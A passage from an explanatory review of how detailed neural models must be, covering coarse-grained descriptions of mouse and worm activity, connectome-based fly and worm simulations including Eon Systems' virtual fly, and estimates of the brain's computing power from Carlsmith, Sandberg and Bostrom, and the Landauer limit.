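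When Yu and colleagues reduced the neurons to ten groups, nine of them amounted to large place cells. Each was active in one stretch of the track, and the stretches were shorter where the mouse spent more time. Activity moved from group to group in a loop that followed the mouse's run. The algorithm had no access to the mouse's position, yet the groups retained high information about it at every level of coarse-graining. Ten groups can carry at most log<sub>2</sub>(10), or 3.3 bits, which is enough to tell ten equally likely stretches apart.

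Merging by correlation also preserved a lot of information about the mouse's position, but the ten groups it produced showed no large loop. Only the irreversible description therefore preserved both position and the direction of the activity.

The method works well here partly because the mouse always ran the same way, which gave the activity a strong direction. A variable that rises and falls equally often contributes no irreversibility, so the algorithm gains nothing by keeping it. The algorithm put most of the cells without a place preference into the remaining group, whose activity was uniform along the track. If those cells were tracking something else, such as how alert the mouse was, this description would have lost that information.

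### Dimension, closure and computation

A description can have few dimensions without being closed. Suppose that one pattern with 97% of the variance follows an animal's arousal, and another with 3% reflects a decision that will determine its next movement. A researcher who keeps 95% of the variance keeps only the first pattern. The resulting description has one variable and fits the recording well, but it can't predict what the animal will do, or any later activity that depends on the decision. Principal components analysis ranks patterns by variance, and the patterns with the most variance don't necessarily govern what happens next.

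Activity with a high dimension can still have a simple description. If 100 place cells were each active in their own hundredth of a track, and the mouse spent equal time everywhere on it, the participation ratio of their activity would be 99. Yet one number, the mouse's position, would determine which cell is active. Principal components analysis needs many axes because its axes are straight and the activity follows a curved path. Perich compares this to a sheet of paper folded into a crane, which takes up three dimensions but still has a two-dimensional surface. In rats, the activity of grid cells, which help the animals navigate, spans about six dimensions by principal components analysis but lies on a doughnut-shaped surface, where two numbers specify each point.

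The number of dimensions also depends on the starting variables. Stephens, Osborne and Bialek (2010), in *Searching for simplicity*, filmed the worm *C. elegans* as it crawled. Four dimensions captured about 95% of the variance when they described its posture by the angles along its body, but the variance in the raw pixels of the same films was spread over hundreds of dimensions.

They then tested something close to closure. From two of the four dimensions they calculated how far along its cycle the wave in the worm's body was and how fast it was moving. They used the films to estimate a rule for how these two numbers change between frames, which are a thirty-second of a second apart, with a random term for what the numbers leave out. Without adjusting the rule further, they used it to predict that a worm crawling forwards would go 15.7 seconds on average, or about 500 frames, before reversing.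 The real worms took 16.3 seconds.

That test concerned posture, which is behaviour, but researchers could apply it to neural variables. They would fit a rule for how the coarse variables change over a short step, run it much further forward, and then check whether finer variables improve the forecast, as Dehghani proposes. Reductions of neural data often fail at the first step because, as Yu and colleagues note, merging states generally makes the future depend on the past as well as the present. Even variables that passed might only track the computation, as a clock's hands track its gears. To find out whether they carry it, an experimenter would have to push the activity along one of them and see whether the animal's behaviour changes as the description predicts.

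## Whole-nervous-system models built from wiring diagrams

In the fruit fly, researchers can already run this kind of test on models made of point neurons. They have a connectome, a map of how neurons connect and by how many synapses, and flies bred so that light switches a chosen type of cell on or off. If a model predicts that activating a cell type makes the fly extend its feeding tube, they can activate those cells and check whether it does. Function in these tests mostly means behaviour.

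### A fly brain with one free parameter

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from the central brain of an adult fly. The model treats every cell as an identical leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which rests at −52 millivolts, fires at −45 and stays silent without input. A connection's strength is its number of synapses times 0.275 millivolts. The connection is inhibitory if software predicts from electron microscope images that the sending cell releases GABA or glutamate, and excitatory otherwise.

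They adjusted only that constant, choosing it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would make MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the feeding tube, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. With this value, one spike through one synapse raises the voltage by only about 0.04 millivolts, because the synaptic input fades in about 5 milliseconds and the voltage takes about 20 milliseconds to follow it. A single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses at once to make a resting cell fire.

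The tuning guarantees that sugar excites MN9, but little else. Shiu and colleagues simulated activating each of 106 cell types in the brain's feeding region, then activated the same cells in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would drive MN9, and activating 10 of them did lift the feeding tube. It predicted no effect for the other 95 types, but activating 4 of them also lifted the tube. The model was therefore right for 95% of the types, but always predicting no effect would have been right for 87%. Of all 164 predictions that the researchers could check, 91% agreed with experiments, or 84% excluding this screen.

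Some of the model's correct predictions were less obvious. Earlier work had linked a group of taste neurons, Ir94e, to attraction to salt. The model predicted that they suppress feeding, though less strongly than bitter-sensing neurons. In real flies, activating the Ir94e neurons reduced the response to a weak sugar solution but did not block the response to a strong one. Activating the bitter-sensing neurons blocked the response even to the strong solution.

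In the grooming circuit, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to a cell that triggers cleaning of the antennae, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would excite this cell strongly, and calcium imaging confirmed it. In the simulation, three inhibitory cells cancel the effect of the second group, so the direct synapse counts alone would have been misleading.

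The result also depends on the actual wiring. When Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated MN9 in 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all simulations that used the real map.

The errors have identifiable causes. One cell type, Phantom, inhibits another inhibitory cell and may release the feeding circuit by doing so. This has no effect in the model because the second cell is already silent. Another type, Usnea, probably signals with neuropeptides, small proteins that can act outside synapses, which the model leaves out. Shiu and colleagues also don't expect the absolute firing rates to be right. Their model preserves which cells turn a behaviour on or off, which is much less than preserving each cell's spikes.

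Such a crude model may work partly because the fly's circuits are fairly separate. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* describes a mathematical analysis in which small, independent groups of neurons best accounted for the brain's dynamics, and stimulating one group had little effect outside it. If so, a model could be right about feeding even if it were wrong about most of the rest of the brain.

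### Training the unknown parameters

Assuming that all neurons are identical works poorly in the fly's visual system, where many neurons don't spike. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) kept the wiring fixed and let the properties of cells vary by type. In this study, function means how each cell type responds to moving images.

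Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Each type has an unknown time constant and resting voltage, and each connected pair of types has an unknown strength per synapse, for a total of 734 unknowns. There would be well over a million if the wiring were also unknown. The researchers fit these parameters by training the model to estimate from film clips how each part of the scene was moving. A small additional network computed the estimate from the current activity of the model's cells. It had no access to earlier activity, so it could not detect motion by itself. The training used no recordings of real neurons.

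They trained 50 versions and compared them with recordings from 26 earlier studies. The median prediction of whether a cell type responds more strongly to light getting brighter or darker was right for all 32 types where experiments had established the answer. The models also correctly identified T4 and T5 as the fly's motion detectors, and predicted that the cells that provide their input are not selective for direction.

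Lappalainen and colleagues then left out parts of their method. With the full wiring but random parameters, the model still accurately predicted neurons' preference for brighter or darker light, but predicted direction selectivity poorly. When trained with only the average wiring between cell types, it predicted neural activity poorly.

They also tested how many cell types the model needed. T4 and T5 each come in four subtypes, one per direction of motion, and giving all four the same parameters did not worsen the predictions. When all 37 excitatory types shared one set of parameters and all the inhibitory types shared another, the predictions were about as bad as with random parameters. These tests reduced the number of distinct parameters but kept all 45,669 cells. The second result is still a warning for population models, which often use a single excitatory type and also average over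 cells.

The model treats nearly all the cells as point neurons, which the researchers justify by the small size of many neurons in this part of the brain. The exception is CT1, one of the largest cells in the fly's brain, which spans the whole visual system on one side of the brain. Because its parts are electrically separate, the model gives it one compartment for each of 721 columns in each of two regions, or 1,442 in all.

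### How far wiring fixes activity

The 50 trained versions did not all learn the same mechanism. In one group, the T4c cells responded to upward motion, as they do in flies. In a second group they responded to downward motion, and in a third they had no preferred direction. The average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the error was only 0.4% higher with the direction reversed than with the correct direction. Recording from T4c in a fly shows which group is correct, and therefore also how two of T4c's input cells, Mi4 and Mi9, behave.

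*Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) develops a general theory of this problem. One artificial network, the "teacher", stands in for the brain. A second network, the "student", has the same connections but unknown cell properties, and learns to reproduce what the teacher does.

A single cell that excites itself shows why the connections may not be enough to predict activity. Suppose the feedback has a known strength of 0.8 and the cell receives an outside input of 1. Its activity x settles where x = g(0.8x + 1), where g is the cell's gain, or how strongly it responds to input. Activity settles at 0.83 when g = 0.5 and at 5 when g = 1. When g = 1.3, it grows until something else stops it. The connectome is the same in all three cases, but g can be calculated from one measurement of the settled activity.

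The theory gives a similar result for larger networks. In the talk *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (World Wide listing, 2024), Beiran reported that the connectome often doesn't determine a network's dynamics, even when the network performs a specific task. Beiran also reported that recordings from a small subset of the neurons can remove the ambiguity, and that the theory can indicate which neurons to record. This is plausible because there are comparatively few unknowns. A network of 1,000 neurons can have up to a million connection strengths, but only 2,000 unknown cell properties if each cell has two.

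Lappalainen and colleagues got a more optimistic result with artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. When the simulated "connectome" showed only which cells were connected, the correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85 for networks with 10% of possible connections and 0.38 for those with 80%. When it also included noisy estimates of connection strength, the correlation exceeded 0.9 for both. But signals in those networks ran in only one direction, whereas Beiran and Litwin-Kumar studied networks with feedback, where a small error in a cell's gain can return to the cell and grow. Cortex has extensive feedback, so their result probably applies to it better.

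The theory also assumes that the student's neurons have the right equations and that only their parameters are unknown. A point neuron fitted to a cell with active dendrites would have the wrong equations, and a few recordings might not correct that.

### A fly model in a simulated body

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean itself and eats. A co-founder described "multiple distinct behaviors driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics" in a post quoted by Futurism. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes the work more modestly as an integration of existing brain and body models.

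The simulated fly's brain is Shiu and colleagues' model. Every 15 milliseconds, software converts events in the virtual world into sensory neuron activity, runs the brain model, and reads the activity of a few of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. The software turns this activity into simple commands that other programs use to move the body.

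| Behaviour | From the brain model | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Signals for speed and steering | The leg movements, from controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Grooming | The signal to clean the antennae | The cleaning movements |
| Feeding | Activity of MN9 when the fly tastes sugar | The movement of the simulated feeding tube |
| Seeing | Almost no effect on behaviour so far | Visual activity, from the model of Lappalainen and colleagues |
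| Learning | Largely missing | Nothing |

Eon's team chose by hand how strongly each sensory event drives the brain and how strongly each descending neuron drives the body. The company says the result doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to recover the fly's whole behaviour.

Critics object that the body could make almost any brain look competent. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the body's stabilisers can turn badly timed signals into normal steps. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, a group led by Bing Wen Brunton made a virtual fly walk by connecting its body to a simulation of a worm's nervous system and training an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. Srinivas Turaga, a co-author of the visual-system study, told The Transmitter that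 any random network connected to the body in Eon's way might also produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly". A virtual fly can also walk without a simulated nervous system. The one in Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* is controlled by a network trained on the motions of real flies.

The demonstration therefore adds little evidence about point neurons beyond what Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), a company blog post, reports "91% behavior accuracy" for the virtual fly. That figure does not appear in Eon's account, and it matches the share of predictions that experiments confirmed for the brain model without a body.

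#### The missing control

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison missing from Eon's demonstration, between a simulated brain and a scrambled one in the same body. The researchers used a 172,433-neuron map of one female fly's brain and nerve cord and kept every parameter at the value Shiu and colleagues had used. Two fixed, untrained rules connected the network to the body. Twenty simulated flies searched for 32 odour sources behind walls in nine arenas and reached 95% of them. When the researchers rewired the network at random, keeping each cell's number of connections and their signs, the flies reached 18%.

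This shows that the exact wiring matters, but the wiring does less of the navigating than one might conclude from the numbers. One of the fixed rules sets the turning direction from the difference in odour between left and right. Besides driving the legs and steering away from obstacles, the network supplies one number, the balance between cells that favour approaching an odour and cells that favour avoiding it. Those cells carry the output of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about odours. In a separate arena, flies reached no sources after the researchers removed their mushroom bodies, but reached every source when the missing number was set to a constant.

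Their tests without a body are more informative about the neurons. They tested 15 pathways with known roles, and 7 met criteria they had set in advance. A pathway usually worked if it supplied at least about 2% of its target's input synapses. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports a related division in the fly larva, where the number and strength of connections govern the overall response and the exact wiring governs how inputs are routed.

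Several failures came from missing signals between cells. The giant fibre, which triggers escape jumps, did not drive its motor neuron until the researchers added a connection to represent the direct electrical link between the two cells in real flies. Stimulating a steering neuron turned the simulated fly the wrong way when the rest of the network was silent. In real flies these neurons slow the legs on one side, and a silent network has no activity to reduce.

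The same parameters also gave weaker responses on this map than on the original. Sugar neurons firing at 100 spikes per second, the rate Shiu and colleagues had used for tuning, did not activate MN9, and at 200 spikes per second they made it fire at only 1.9 spikes per second.

#### Adding learning

Minnick and colleagues also added a learning rule, which Eon's fly lacks. The rule weakens active synapses from Kenyon cells, the main cells of the mushroom body, onto certain output cells when a punishment signal arrives. After training with an odour, none of the 20 flies approached it, but punishment without any odour had the same effect. In the model, about two-thirds of the Kenyon cells fire even without an odour, whereas in real flies 5 to 10% respond to a given odour. The flies learned to avoid the odour specifically only after Minnick and colleagues reduced one class of synapses to 15%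 of its strength, which brought the activity down to a realistic level. So the learned behaviour needed a second tuned parameter, as well as a rule that the connectome does not contain.

#### The male nervous system

A map published in September 2026 covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fly. It contains 166,700 neurons and 124.2 million synaptic connections, according to Nexithon Technologies. People have checked the neurons on both sides of only 40.1% of those connections. The map lets a modeller follow a signal from a sense organ to the neurons that move the legs, which is not possible with Eon's brain-only model. Within days, hobbyists had connected it to characters in *Minecraft* and *Doom*. These demonstrations have the same weakness as the walking worm-fly, because a game character moves in response to any signal its controls receive.

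### The worm's wiring and its signals

The roundworm *C. elegans* is a harder case for connectome models. It has 302 neurons, the same ones in every animal, and researchers have known most of its wiring since the 1980s. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how signals travel through this wiring. In 113 immobilised worms, they activated one neuron at a time with light and recorded calcium in the others, covering 23,433 pairs, about two-thirds of those possible in the head.

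Only 6% of the pairs responded reliably enough to pass the researchers' test, and many pairs with a direct connection showed no response. A simulation built from the connectome predicted response sizes less accurately than guessing the average response for every pair. Fitting the strength and sign of every known connection to the data improved the match, but it remained poor, so wrong synaptic weights can't be the whole explanation.

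Part of the explanation is that neurons also release neuropeptides, which drift through the tissue to cells with the right receptors. The neuron RID has few, weak outgoing connections, but activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the connectome-based simulation predicted would not respond. In mutant worms that cannot release these signals normally, the responses shrank or disappeared. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way, some in less than a second. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* presents a draft map of this second network and finds that it is densely connected.

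The simulation also matched the mutants poorly, though somewhat better than it matched normal worms, so peptides don't explain everything. The simulation uses assumed time constants, and the worms were a modified strain that moves much less than wild ones.

The worm shows that voltages and synapses alone may not be enough to predict how a nervous system's activity changes. A modeller wouldn't necessarily need detailed neurons to fix this, and could keep the cells as points and add the concentration of each important peptide as a slow variable, as population models do with fatigue. But the modeller would need to know which cells release and detect each peptide, and a map of synapses doesn't show this.

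The worm and fly results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests differ. Shiu and colleagues mostly tested whether activating a cell turns on a behaviour, in circuits with strong and well-studied connections. Randi and colleagues tested how large the response is for every pair of neurons they could measure. Even in the worm, pairs tended to respond more when the connectome predicted a large response. Randi and colleagues also note that signalling by diffusion may suit a tiny animal but be slower or weaker in a larger brain.

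### From small brains to cortex

Many neurons in flies and worms have fixed roles. An experimenter can find MN9 in any fly, activate it and expect the same movement. In cortex, nobody can find the matching cell in another animal, so testing a connectome model requires the wiring and activity of the same individual. Zanichelli and colleagues call such datasets exceptionally rare and recommend collecting them first in worms, zebrafish larvae and flies, to find out which biological details a model needs before anyone pays for such data from a mammalian brain.

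Some of what researchers learn from fly models should carry over to mammals. Mammals also have electrical connections, neuropeptides and background activity, and a model of cortex without them could fail for similar reasons. The evidence on dendrites carries over less well. Lappalainen and colleagues could use point neurons because most of their cells are small, and they had to split up the one very large cell. Pyramidal cells have long dendrites with thousands of inputs, and none of these fly models include anything like the nonlinear events that made pyramidal cells hard to copy. Point neurons may therefore be good enough for the fly but not for cortex.

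The mushroom body may be the fairest comparison, because learning rather than fixed wiring determines what its output means to the fly. In the connectome model, far too many of its Kenyon cells fired. Minnick and colleagues trace most of this error to the antennal lobe, which passes signals from the smell receptors to the mushroom body and is where, they say, the connectome taken at face value departs furthest from the real animal. The model treats the chemical synapses of one class of antennal-lobe cells as full-strength excitation, and the activity then sustains itself. A similar mistake could be much harder to notice in cortex, where no one knows what each cell's activity should be.

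Work on mammals has started with a map of part of the mouse's visual cortex, which combines wiring with recordings from nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons in the same tissue. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes artificial networks that start from wiring based on this map and do better on decision tasks than networks without that wiring. Training can change the connections, so this is evidence that cortical wiring is a useful starting point. It doesn't test whether point neurons with that wiring would reproduce what the mouse's cells do.

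## How the choice of level changes estimates of the brain's computing power

Nobody has shown how detailed a description of the human cortex must be to preserve its function, so anyone who estimates the brain's computing power has to assume a level of detail. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* collects published estimates, which range from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP/s. In the AI forecasts that use these figures, function means task performance.

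### Four ways to estimate

Carlsmith's 2020 report is still a standard reference. It asks how many FLOP/s would let a computer perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, given the right software. Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

- The mechanistic method counts the operations needed to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to preserve task performance.
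- The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job an artificial system can already do, and scales up.
- The limit method uses the brain's energy supply and the physics of computation to set a ceiling.
- The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move signals around.

Carlsmith gives the most weight to the mechanistic method, which yields a range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks, and puts the chance that they require more than 10<sup>21</sup> at less than 10%. Carlsmith describes the calculations as back-of-the-envelope.

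Estimates from the functional method depend heavily on what counts as the function. Hans Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion, as the retina does, takes about 10<sup>9</sup> calculations per second. Carlsmith roughly estimates that artificial networks trained to predict the retina's output spikes would need 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s for the whole retina, at least 10,000 times as much. He notes that the retina does more than detect edges and motion, so Moravec's figure is incomplete.

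The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass, energy use or synapses. Scaling up Moravec's retina figure by these factors gives 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup>, and scaling up the figures from the spike-predicting networks gives 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup>. Carlsmith treats the second range as only weak evidence that the mechanistic range is too low, because the networks may be much bigger than they need to be.

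Estimates based on vision are lower. A standard image classifier uses about 10<sup>9</sup> operations per picture, and people recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s. The visual cortex has roughly 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, which would put the whole brain at 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s. That is surely too low, because the visual cortex does far more than sort pictures into a thousand categories.

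For the communication method, AI Impacts estimates how many connections the brain's signals cross per second and compares this with how fast supercomputers follow links in a large network. Supercomputers that match the brain on this measure perform about 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. The comparison assumes that brains balance communication and arithmetic as supercomputers do, an assumption AI Impacts has not investigated.

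### Counting spikes at synapses

The mechanistic method assumes that a process inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. On this assumption, a model that gets those signals right can leave out everything else.

The simplest estimate multiplies the number of synaptic events per second by the number of operations each event takes. The brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and each receives a spike 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, which gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> events per second. In a basic point neuron, each event adds the strength of the synapse to the cell's voltage, which takes one floating-point operation (FLOP). Carlsmith allows up to 100 to cover the rise and fall of the synaptic current and leave room for other complications. The resulting estimate is 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>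 FLOP/s.

Evidence has considerably narrowed the range of plausible firing rates. Many older estimates assumed 100 spikes per second per neuron. Carlsmith relies on Lennie (2003), who calculated from the energy each spike uses that cortical neurons average about 0.16 spikes per second. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Replacing 100 spikes per second with 1 cuts an estimate a hundredfold without changing the level of description.

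How often a simulation updates its synapses affects the estimate even more. Carlsmith's count assumes that a silent synapse requires no computation. A program that updates every synapse every millisecond performs 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> updates per second for the same model, at least a thousand times more.

A program simulating the brain also has to compute whether each neuron fires. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but the program may have to check each neuron a thousand times a second, so neurons and synapses require similar amounts of computation. The Izhikevich model, a point neuron with two variables that reproduces many firing patterns, takes 13 operations per millisecond, or about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for 10<sup>11</sup> neurons. A single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley model takes 1,200 per millisecond, or about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s for the same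 number of neurons. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley figure is more than the brain's tasks require.

### From points to branches

The same arithmetic works at finer levels. The table assumes 10<sup>11</sup> neurons in every row. The three Hodgkin–Huxley rows include the cells' membranes but not the synapses.

| Description | Updates per second | Operations per update | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
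| Point neurons, each synapse updated when a spike arrives | 10<sup>13</sup>–10<sup>15</sup> | 1–100 | 10<sup>13</sup>–10<sup>17</sup> |
| Point neurons, every synapse updated each millisecond | 10<sup>17</sup>–10<sup>18</sup> | 1 | 10<sup>17</sup>–10<sup>18</sup> |
| Hodgkin–Huxley cells with one segment | 10<sup>15</sup> | 120 | 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Hodgkin–Huxley cells with 5 segments | 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 120 | 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
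| Hodgkin–Huxley cells with 639 segments | 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 120 | 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Seven-layer network copy of each cell | 10<sup>14</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Smallest successful network copy of each cell | 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> |

Beniaguev and colleagues used a seven-layer network to copy a layer 5 cell with 639 segments. Each of the 128 units in the network's first layer weights 1,278 inputs at each of 35 time steps, which takes 5.7 million multiplications in total. The other six layers add 3.4 million. Each multiplication comes with an addition, so the network needs about 20 million operations per millisecond.

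That copy was the main positive evidence Carlsmith found for requirements around 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second, though Carlsmith suspected that a smaller network might be enough. The later copy, with 5,329 parameters, matched the same cell slightly better. It needs about 10,000 operations per millisecond, assuming one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which reduces the estimate for the brain about 2,000-fold, to 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. Even this probably overstates the computation needed, because it treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell. The cerebral cortex has only about 10 to 20 billion neurons. If only those need such a copy, the estimate falls to 1 to 2 × 10<sup>17</sup>, near the top of Carlsmith's range.

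Estimates for compartmental models disagree by several orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's figure is 10<sup>24</sup>, which he calls very loose. He starts from the seven-layer copy and multiplies by about 1,000, because the copy ran about 2,000 times faster than the compartmental model. But running time is a poor guide to the amount of arithmetic. By the table's count, the copy does about 25 times more arithmetic than the model it imitates. It probably runs faster because modern chips are built for the arithmetic that artificial networks use. The table's figure of 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> is on the low side, since the layer 5 model has more kinds of ion channel than the Hodgkin–Huxley model, and some simulations need shorter time steps.

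In November 2025, researchers at the Allen Institute and Japan's University of Electro-Communications reported the largest detailed simulation so far, a model of the whole mouse cortex run on the Fugaku supercomputer. It had about 9 million compartmental neurons and 26 billion synapses, and one second of activity took about 32 seconds to simulate. Fugaku performs roughly 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. If the simulation used the whole machine at full speed, each simulated second took 1.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, or about 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> per neuron. At that rate, a brain with 10<sup>11</sup> neurons would need 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP/s. Simulations of this kind usually reach only a fraction of a machine's full speed, so the true number of operations was probably well below this estimate.

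### Dendrites, learning and other signals

Carlsmith doubts that dendrites add much to the computation required, partly because of an argument suggested by Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. A point neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs, at one operation each, and applies one nonlinear function to the total, at ten operations, needs 1,010 operations. If the cell instead has ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own function before the soma combines the results, it needs only 1,120. Since dendrites form a tree, the number of such functions can't exceed the number of inputs, so the number of operations can rise at most about 11-fold.

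This holds if the program processes all 1,000 inputs at every time step. If it processes only spikes, a thousand inputs that each fire once a second deliver an average of one spike per millisecond, so a point neuron needs only one addition and one nonlinear function per millisecond, or 11 operations. A hundred branches whose functions also run every millisecond would add about 1,000 operations, so including dendrites would multiply the cell's operation count by about a hundred.

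A program could avoid most of that increase by evaluating a branch only when a spike reaches it, at about a dozen operations. The recordings from living mice suggest that this might work, at least for cells in a quiet animal, because Wong-Campos and colleagues observed local events in the branches only a few times a minute. Paul Christiano, another adviser, suggested to Carlsmith that a program could instead collect a neuron's inputs over several time steps and then calculate its output for the whole period at once.

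Carlsmith considers several possible learning rules. The simplest strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the two cells it joins, using perhaps three to five operations per update. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. A more elaborate model, in which each synapse has several variables that change at different speeds, might multiply the computation by 2 to 30. Energy use also suggests that learning needs only modest computation, because more than half the energy of the neocortex goes to ordinary signalling, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. Carlsmith concludes that learning probably fits within the same range of up to 100 operations per synaptic event.

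These rules give dendrites no special role, although recordings suggest that learning may depend on the state of individual branches. Adding one variable for each of 100 branches per cell, and updating it every millisecond with ten operations, would take 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s for the whole brain, which is the top of Carlsmith's range. The estimate would be much higher if the brain also learns by adjusting individual ion channels, as the neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith, because there are many more channels than synapses.

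Signals other than ordinary spikes matter more for function than for the amount of computation needed. Carlsmith expects them to add little because each kind is slower, less targeted, rarer or less clearly relevant to tasks than ordinary spikes. Releasing one packet of neuropeptides may take about 400 spikes. The worm experiments showed that a model without neuropeptides can simulate a nervous system's activity very inaccurately, but a few slowly changing concentrations take little computation once someone knows what they do. Electrical connections between neurons are a possible exception, because current flows through them all the time. A program might have to update each one every millisecond, while an ordinary synapse needs an update about once a second. Electrical connections would then add little computation only if they are at least a thousand times rarer than ordinary synapses.

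Even 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s may be more than enough. Carlsmith's (2020) shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, lists noise, redundancy and low-dimensional activity among neurons, any of which could make it unnecessary to model each cell and synapse. Another reason is that evolution had to work with slow, unreliable parts and could not redesign the brain from scratch. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more convincing than those for higher ones.

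### What a full simulation would take

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate the brain at a series of levels. Emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal workings as well as its performance. Zanichelli and colleagues report that these estimates range from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith notes that one estimate, for the random behaviour of single molecules, is as high as 10<sup>43</sup>.

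Most participants at Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop on brain emulation expected the right level to lie between a network of spiking neurons, estimated to need 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPS, and a model that includes the cell's metabolism, estimated to need 10<sup>25</sup>. A model of the cells' detailed electrical behaviour falls between the two, at 10<sup>22</sup>. Carlsmith points out that people who attend such a workshop are not a random sample of neuroscientists.

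Even the coarsest entry, a population model at 10<sup>15</sup>, is a hundred times higher than the low end of Carlsmith's count for individual neurons. A coarser description should need less computing power, so the difference must come from different counting methods.

Zanichelli and colleagues calculate the computing power needed to simulate a human brain in real time under two scenarios. The simpler one has integrate-and-fire neurons, with synapses whose current rises and fades. The other has Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with five segments each, and synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen with use. They find that either simulation would need a large cluster, but one within the range of the biggest systems built for AI. Their example is xAI's Colossus, whose original 100,000 chips could in theory perform over 10<sup>20</sup> low-precision FLOP/s.

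Neither scenario includes long-term changes in synapses, so the simulated brain could not form new memories. Both also leave out glial cells and neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave). A model with hundreds of segments per neuron would need proportionally more computing power.

These estimates assume that the program updates everything at each step, typically every 0.1 milliseconds. For 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, that is 10<sup>19</sup> updates per second, compared with at most 10<sup>15</sup> synaptic events at Carlsmith's firing rates. Zanichelli and colleagues find that updating synapses only when spikes arrive lowers the total by several orders of magnitude. The reduction is smaller in dense networks with high firing rates, because tracking so many events also takes computation. Hodgkin–Huxley cells can't easily use this method, because their variables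 change continuously.

Memory and the speed of moving data are now bigger obstacles than arithmetic to simulating a brain the size of a mouse's or a human's. Storing one 32-bit number for each of 10<sup>15</sup> synapses takes 4 petabytes, and El Capitan, one of the world's largest supercomputers, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. The peak arithmetic speed of chips has roughly tripled every two years, while memory access speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, those rates make arithmetic about 240 times faster, memory access 10 times and connections 5 times. An estimate in FLOP/s is therefore becoming a poorer guide to whether a given machine can run a brain model.

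### The energy ceiling

Physics sets a limit that doesn't depend on the level of description. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information costs at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

20 / (3 × 10<sup>−21</sup>) ≈ 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second.

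Carlsmith quotes a higher ceiling of 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> from Sandberg (2016), who used 1.3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per erasure. The formula gives that energy with a base-10 logarithm in place of the natural one.

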